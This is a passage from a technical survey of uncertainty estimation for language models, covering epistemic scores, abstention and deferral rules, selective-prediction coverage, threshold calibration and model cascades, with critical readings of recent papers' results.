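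*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) makes the same point about exact Bayesian inference. If there are only two hypotheses and they predict different things everywhere, then once data from one region rule out the wrong hypothesis, no uncertainty remains, even far from the data.

D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks, for which the exact posterior is a Gaussian process. Whether uncertainty rose away from the data depended on the prior implied by the network's architecture. It rises when similarity between inputs falls off with distance, as in the formula GAPA uses. With several common architectures, the uncertainty didn't reflect where the data were, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite networks gave consistent results. They add that good generalisation may conflict with OOD detection, since a model that has learned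 to add, for example, should be confident about sums it has never seen.

A low AUROC on unfamiliar inputs is therefore evidence against a score only if we have an independent reason, such as a reference posterior, to think the model should be uncertain about those inputs.

### Twelve scores and an invented creature

Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested how well twelve scores predict answer quality within each dataset, rather than whether the scores separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. They treated errors on familiar questions as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty and errors on unfamiliar questions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

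The model was Llama-2-7b-chat. The familiar datasets were CoQA, which asks about short stories, and bAbIQA, which asks where characters have gone. The unfamiliar dataset was ALCUNA, which asks about invented entities such as the Cliteulata. Success was measured by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if rejecting the answers with the highest scores first matches the ideal order, 0 if it is no better than rejecting at random, and negative if it is worse.

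Wang and colleagues conclude that P(True) and density-based scores capture epistemic uncertainty better. Density-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the model's internal representation is from the centre of a set of reference representations. The table gives the ratio for five of the twelve scores, with either the language model Gemma or students judging answer quality.

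| Score | CoQA, Gemma | CoQA, students | ALCUNA, Gemma | ALCUNA, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.42 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Robust density estimation | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.33 |

These results hardly support the conclusion. With Gemma's grades, the Mahalanobis distance was the best of the twelve scores on ALCUNA, but the other density-based score and P(True) did slightly worse than random. With the students' grades, token entropy was best, and the Mahalanobis distance and P(True) beat only one other score. Wang and colleagues say that P(True) isn't effective on ALCUNA and that they tested only one unfamiliar dataset.

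Clearer numbers would not have shown whether a score measures ignorance, because the model can't have learned facts about invented entities. A perfect measure of ignorance would be about equally high for every ALCUNA question, so its ratio would be close to 0. The answers differ in quality because the prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know", and Wang and colleagues gave this answer the top grade. A score can therefore get a high ratio by being low for that phrase and high for made-up answers. Token entropy may have done well this way, since a stock phrase has predictable tokens.

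Errors on familiar questions aren't necessarily aleatoric, either. A model that misreads a short story might read it correctly after more training.

### Fitting a score on one dataset and testing it on another

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* uses "out-of-distribution" in yet another sense. Its method is for questions that come with a text containing the answer. As described at the start, it defines epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from an ideal model. Since nobody has the ideal model, the paper substitutes the same language model with the best possible prompt. If $h$ is the list of final activations under the actual prompt, $h^*$ the list under the best prompt and $W$ the output matrix, then

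$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)\le 2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^*-h\rVert.$$

The best prompt is unknown too, so the method assumes that three features account for most of the gap: whether the model relies on the supplied text, whether it understands the text, and whether it is honest. It estimates them from 256 answers labelled right or wrong:

1. Run the model on each example with two contrasting prompts, such as an instruction to look at the text and an instruction to use its own knowledge.
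2. Find the main direction in which the activations differ between the two prompts. Do this for each feature, and choose the layer where it best predicts correctness.
3. For a new answer, measure the activations along the three directions and add them up, using weights fitted to predict correctness.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* tested this with three models on three sets of questions. The method's prediction rejection ratio was the highest, or tied for the highest, in seven of the nine combinations. Its largest lead was with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, where its ratio was 0.67 and the next best method's was 0.54. With only 64 labelled examples, its ratio there was still 0.57. The method did badly with Mistral-7B on questions about long stories, some of which were too long for that model to process.

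For the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the paper fitted the method on one set of questions and applied it to another. The method held up better than a classifier trained directly on the activations. The new questions were unlike the labelled examples used for fitting, but nothing suggests they were unfamiliar to the language models. A score that tracks ignorance should keep working when the questions change, so the test is still worthwhile. But the labels record only whether answers were right, so the result is evidence that the method's error predictions generalize to new questions.

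The choice of ideal model also limits what the score can measure. The ideal model has the same weights as the real one, so a fact absent from both the weights and the prompt is missing from both models and adds nothing to the gap between them. The gap measures what a better prompt could fix, whereas epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty that more training data could reduce. This difference matters more when the model has to answer from memory than when the supplied text contains the answer.

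## What should an abstention or deferral policy do with these scores?

When an uncertainty score is high, a system has several alternatives to giving its answer. Each one pays off under different conditions.

| Action | When it pays off |
|---|---|
| Abstain | The answer is likely to be wrong, for whatever reason |
| Defer to an expert | The expert is likely enough to do better to justify the cost |
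| Ask for clarification | The right answer depends on what the user meant |
| Gather training data | The data that one can collect would prevent future errors |

### A coin toss and two facts

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstention in 1970. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest answer, $c_e$ the cost of an error and $c_a$ the cost of abstaining. Answering costs $c_e(1-p)$ on average, so the system should answer when

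$$p\ge 1-\frac{c_a}{c_e}.$$

If the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for abstaining, the system should answer when it is at least 80 per cent likely to be right, whatever the reason for the doubt.

Deferral follows a different rule, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains. A system should defer when the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose asking costs 1 and the model is split 50/50 on three questions: one about a coin toss, one about a fact the expert probably knows, and one about a fact nobody recorded.

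| Question | Expert is right | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Recorded fact | 95% | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Unrecorded fact | 50% | 5 | 6 | 2 |

If the system can only answer or abstain, it should abstain on all three, so a score that merges ignorance with randomness does no harm. If it can only answer or defer, it should answer the coin question and defer the recorded-fact question to the expert. Total uncertainty is the same for both, so no threshold on it can separate them. Deferring both gives a loss of 7.5 and answering both gives a loss of 10, compared with 6.5 for the right choice on each.

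An epistemic score would separate a coin toss from a recorded fact the model hasn't learned. It would not separate a fact the expert knows from one the expert doesn't, because the model is equally uncertain about both and the score contains no information about the expert. A good deferral policy also needs evidence of what the expert knows, such as past answers to similar questions. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reweights the probabilities of the possible answers according to the expert's loss on each, so the system defers when a question is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert.

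When a model acts over many steps, the policy should also consider whether intervening would still help. Lin and colleagues point out that two situations can carry the same risk of failure even though a quick question would prevent failure in one and nothing could prevent it in the other. For example, an agent that is 70 per cent likely to have misunderstood its instructions should ask before it deletes the files. After the deletion, the risk score may be just as high, but asking no longer helps. A single threshold on risk is therefore optimal only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk.

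### Abstaining only on ignorance

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a rule that abstains on epistemic uncertainty alone. The rule abstains when the expected regret, the extra loss a predictor incurs compared with the best possible predictor, exceeds a fixed penalty. No predictor can be right about a fair coin more than half the time on average, so the regret for the coin toss is zero and the rule answers. With the penalties above, answering incurs an average penalty of 5, while abstaining would incur 2.

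One of their examples shows how much the two rules can differ. The task is to predict a number $y$ from $x$, and most inputs lie close to $x=0$. The variance of the noise in $y$ is $0.1+0.04(x+8)^2$, which is smallest at $x=-8$ and equals 2.66 at $x=0$. Someone who knew the process exactly and faced a penalty of 1 for abstaining would answer only when $x$ is between about −12.7 and −3.3, a range that contains fewer than one input in 1,000. With ten training examples and the same penalty, a model following the epistemic rule answers near $x=0$, where the training examples are, even though the outcomes there are noisier.

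The epistemic rule makes sense for a weather service, whose users want the best available forecast even when the weather is hard to predict, but it is a poor rule for a system whose wrong answers cause harm.

Some developers may care about both. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider a developer who limits both the average loss and the average regret on the questions the model answers. If $A$ is the true aleatoric uncertainty and $E$ the true epistemic uncertainty, they prove that the best score for deciding when to abstain has the form

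$$(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1.$$

At $\lambda=\tfrac12$, this score ranks questions by total uncertainty, as Chow's rule does. At $\lambda=1$, it is the epistemic rule. Suppose one question has $A=0.4$ and $E=0$, and another has $A=0$ and $E=0.3$. The first has higher total uncertainty, but at $\lambda=0.75$ the scores are 0.1 and 0.225, so the second is the better one to decline. The epistemic part never gets less weight than the aleatoric part, because it counts towards both limits.

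Paplhám and colleagues also compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate the true regret. Some methods ranked first on one criterion and last on another. Ranking the methods by regret gave a largely different order from ranking them by out-of-distribution (OOD) detection or by usefulness for choosing new training data. Good OOD detection is therefore a weak reason to use a score for deferral.

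### Questions to the user and new training data

When a system decides whether to ask a clarifying question, the relevant uncertainty is about the user's intent. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that picks the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the user's intent and their reply. The system asks the question only if the gain outweighs the bother to the user. Asking users about facts they don't know wastes their time, and looking up facts doesn't reveal what they meant.

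The number of bits of uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which question to ask. Suppose a travel assistant assigns equal probability to a customer wanting a window or an aisle seat, and 80 per cent probability to the customer meaning the larger of two cities with the same name. The uncertainty is 1 bit for the seat and 0.72 bits for the city. But if the wrong seat means a loss of 5 and the wrong city a loss of 500, the expected losses without asking are 2.5 and 100, so it is better to ask about the city. Lin and colleagues say that the best question is the one that most reduces the uncertainty relevant to the decision.

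Choosing training data also takes more than a high epistemic score. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the ideal score for choosing one example to label is the expected reduction in error across all inputs after retraining, whereas epistemic uncertainty describes only that input. For example, labelling an obscure question might remove a 50 per cent chance of error for the one user who asks it, while labelling a common question might cut the error rate by 2 percentage points on a topic that comes up 1,000 times, preventing 20 errors.

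The data the developer can get also matters. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source can remove from the kind that requires a new source. A developer using a score that doesn't distinguish them may collect more of the wrong data.

### How many questions can a system answer safely?

Most deployed systems face the abstention problem first, and researchers study it under the name of selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Lowering the threshold on the uncertainty score reduces coverage, and it also reduces the error rate if the score is any good. A natural measure is therefore the highest coverage that keeps errors below a fixed rate $r$. With accuracy $a$, a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would allow a coverage of

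$$\frac{a}{1-r},$$

up to a maximum of 1. For example, a model that gets 62 of 100 questions right could answer 77 of them at a 20 per cent error limit, made up of the 62 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) measured this on twelve models that answer questions about images, using five benchmarks. It compared the model's stated confidence, token entropy and the spread of sampled answers, none of which needs training. The table gives the best coverage any single method achieved with at most 20 per cent errors.

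| Length of answer | Accuracy | Best coverage | Best method | Coverage with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few words | 62% | 51% | Kernel language entropy | 78% |
| One sentence | 69% | 65% | P(True) | 86% |
| Several sentences | 56% | 36% | P(True) | 70% |

Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between sampled answers instead of sorting them into fixed groups. On short answers it had an AUROC of 0.76, but token entropy reached 0.75 with two passes through the model instead of eleven. Sampling works less well on multiple-choice questions because ten samples fall into only about two groups on average. On long answers, token entropy's AUROC dropped to 0.57 because no single token determines whether a paragraph is right. Kernel language entropy had the highest AUROC on long answers (0.74), although P(True) had higher coverage.

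Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safety-critical use because models make confident errors. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, since it is low when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. A 20 per cent error limit is already lenient. However, the models had only 2 to 72 billion parameters and average accuracies of 48 to 71 per cent. A model with an accuracy above 80 per cent could answer every question within that limit without any score. Coverage varied more between models (20 to 61 per cent) than between methods (17 to 46 per cent), so a developer would often gain more from a better model than from a better score.

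A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee much more coverage. Seifi and colleagues combined token entropy for short answers with P(True) for longer ones, and also flagged any question the model answered with "unknown" when the prompt allowed it. This raised the average AUROC to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy, but coverage rose only from 46 to 48 per cent.

Coverage falls sharply when the error limit is stricter. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, allowed an error rate of only 0.5 per cent. Their method, calibrated variance propagation, starts with a network that has a mean and a variance for every weight. It calculates how the means and variances change from layer to layer in one pass, instead of sampling many sets of weights. Scaling factors fitted on held-out data correct the errors that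 build up across the layers.

| Coverage at 0.5% error | Judging statements about photos (NLVR2) | Questions about photos (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weights only | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Earlier propagation method | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| Average of four sampled networks | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Calibrated variance propagation | 14.6% | 10.8% |

The new method matched four sampled networks in just over half the time. The improvement on NLVR2 is less certain than it looks, because the standard errors over five training runs were above 2 percentage points. Even 14.6 per cent is far below the 84 per cent that a perfect ranking would allow.

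These results are good evidence that a posterior over the weights helps with abstention, but the method isn't post hoc in the sense used in earlier sections, because the variances are learned along with the weights during training and a finished language model doesn't have them. Wieczorek and colleagues have not tested the method on text generation. To decide when to abstain, they use the confidence of the averaged prediction, which reflects total uncertainty, as Chow's rule recommends.

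Scaling alone may not teach models when to abstain. Wieczorek and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues. According to its title, reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions.

### Where does the threshold come from?

Chow's rule needs a probability of error, which a variance of 0.04 or a squared gradient norm of 0.17 does not provide. Neither number alone shows whether it is high enough to justify abstaining. Setting a threshold therefore requires a calibration set, a collection of questions with the model's answers labelled right or wrong, as *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes. A threshold set for one model may not suit another. Gradient norms, for example, ranked right and wrong answers in opposite orders on different models.

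This applies even to scores that need no labels to compute. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) samples five answers and presents the entropy of their final results as a label-free signal linked to epistemic uncertainty. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could avoid choosing a threshold by having the model answer only when all five samples agree, but would still need labelled questions to measure how often the unanimous answers are wrong.

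One solution is to convert the score into a probability of error. *UCCI* (2026) does this for a cascade, a system that tries a cheap model before an expensive one. It maps token confidence to that probability with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. On the paper's own workload, predicted and actual error rates differed by 3 percentage points on average. A developer can then use the costs to set the threshold.

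Another solution is to certify the threshold statistically. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) proposes thresholds on one half of the calibration set and tests them on the other half, from the strictest to the most lenient. A threshold passes if the error rate among answered questions is below the target with 90 per cent confidence. Testing stops at the first failure, and if no threshold passes, the system abstains on every question.

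Certifying a low error rate takes many labelled answers. If the model makes no mistakes on $n$ answered questions, the 90 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate is $1-0.1^{1/n}$. Certifying a 5 per cent error rate therefore takes at least 45 answers, all correct, and certifying 0.5 per cent takes at least 460. At a coverage of 14.6 per cent, a developer would need more than 3,000 questions to find 460 that the model answers.

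It is also worth checking whether a guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions or only of those answered. *RouteNLP* (2026) sets thresholds for a cascade from 500 labelled examples per task and model, and limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly to 5 per cent. The measured share was 4.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 to 6.6. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, up to a quarter of its answers could be wrong within the 5 per cent limit. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) offers guarantees for a chain that ends with a human expert.

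### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested cases where they don't. A threshold certified on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was so strict for the Qwen and Gemma models that they answered none of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions. Moving from NQ to TriviaQA, both sets of factual questions, also left no questions answered.

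The paper attributes the second failure to differences between the two datasets, but the system answered nothing even when it was calibrated only on labelled TriviaQA examples. The score may have been too weak, or the examples too few, to certify any threshold at the required error rate.

Recalibration can also make confidence less accurate, which is less safe than abstaining on everything. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that adjusts token probabilities to predict how often answers agree. The method worked well on data like the calibration data, but when it was calibrated on one set of maths problems and tested on another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities. A version that learned its first stage from data transferred better.

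A useful score can lead to poor decisions when one threshold is used for several kinds of question. Seifi and colleagues fitted one threshold per model and method on a mixture of all their benchmarks. On short answers, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.69, but its threshold led to the right decision (accepting a right answer or flagging a wrong one) only 64.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 62.0 per cent for accepting every answer and 73.4 per cent for kernel language entropy.

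Thresholds sometimes transfer to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, and applied them to a second benchmark, FactScore. Error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, though the trade-off between errors and coverage was worse than on LongFact. The two benchmarks have similar tasks, which probably helped.

*SHIFT-JEV* handles changing questions by keeping a separate threshold for each known type of input. Unknown inputs get the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar data and one on deliberately different data. A measure of unfamiliarity determines which threshold applies, and a separate model estimates the chance of error. This is a good use for scores that detect unfamiliar inputs, because it doesn't assume that the language model lacks knowledge whenever an input is unfamiliar.

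### Does an epistemic score improve deferral?

A cascade lets researchers measure the benefit of deferral directly, by running both models on every question. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) did this in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, using the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Their reported accuracies on 250 GSM8K problems imply the following split.

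| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

Deferral helps only with the 20 per cent of problems that the large model gets right and the small model gets wrong. Semantic entropy, computed from ten of the small model's answers, detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. Its AUROC for identifying the problems where deferral would help was only 0.734, and two further runs gave 0.68 and 0.65.

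The table explains most of the drop. Even a perfect detector of the small model's errors would have an AUROC of only 0.73 for this purpose if it scored errors the large model can fix the same as those it can't. Better error detection therefore wouldn't raise the figure much. A useful signal would have to indicate which errors the large model can fix.

Semantic entropy still improved the cascade. Sending the most uncertain 56 per cent of problems to the large model gave 52.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.5 per cent for sending the same number at random and 48.4 per cent for using the large model every time. The large model's accuracy is surprisingly low for these problems, perhaps because a 256-token limit cut off some solutions. The gain over using it every time may therefore not hold in a better-tuned system.

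The ten samples also cost more than they saved. If the small model needs $k$ samples per question, the large model costs $\gamma$ times as much per answer, and a share $s$ of questions goes to the large model, then the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only if

$$k+s\gamma<\gamma,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma>\frac{k}{1-s}.$$

With ten samples and $s=0.56$, the cascade is cheaper than the large model only if the large model costs more than about 23 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate from the models' sizes that it costs 12 times as much. With five samples, the cascade was cheaper than the large model and still more accurate.

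Pishehvar and colleagues tested PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, which resemble the unrecorded fact in the example above. In a small trial, both models were wrong on 72 per cent of the questions. The researchers dropped the dataset because a larger model can't supply a fact it never learned, and they suggest looking up the answer instead. An accurate epistemic score would be high on such questions, so a policy that defers on high scores would send them to the large model with no benefit.

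A signal can also look useful only because hard questions are easy to recognise. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. The number of digits multiplied by the number of operations detected them about as well, with AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830, and can be calculated without running a model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat a similar measure of difficulty, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution.

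Training a classifier for the deferral decision itself may work better. In a related project, Pishehvar and colleagues trained one on the small model's activations to predict whether the large model would fix an error. Together with semantic entropy, it raised the AUROC for that target from 0.733 to 0.895. The test set had only 26 arithmetic problems, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

The best direct evidence for an epistemic score is still Wang and Holmes's translation experiment, where choosing which sentences to send to an expensive prompt worked better with epistemic uncertainty than with total uncertainty. They measured the area under the deferral curve, which plots average translation quality against the number of sentences sent. The median advantage of the epistemic score was 0.09 to 0.15 for the two GPT-4o models. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it was 0.05 in Tamil and 0.02 in Kurdish,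 where the middle half of the resampled results included zero. They suggest that poor calibration explains the weaker result, since Gemini's calibration error was about three times that of GPT-4o mini.

The experiment suited an epistemic score unusually well because the "expert" was the same model with more examples in its prompt, so reducible uncertainty and the expected gain from deferral were nearly the same. They would differ more if the expert were a person or another model, because the score doesn't measure what that expert knows.

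The score also took a lot of computation. For each sentence, Wang and Holmes generated five sets of four imagined examples and then eight translations per set. That may take as much computation as using the long prompt for every sentence.

Neither experiment tested noise in activations, variances from a reference dataset or last-layer perturbation. A direct test would score the same questions with one of these methods and with plain confidence, then compare how well each picks out the questions that only the expert gets right.
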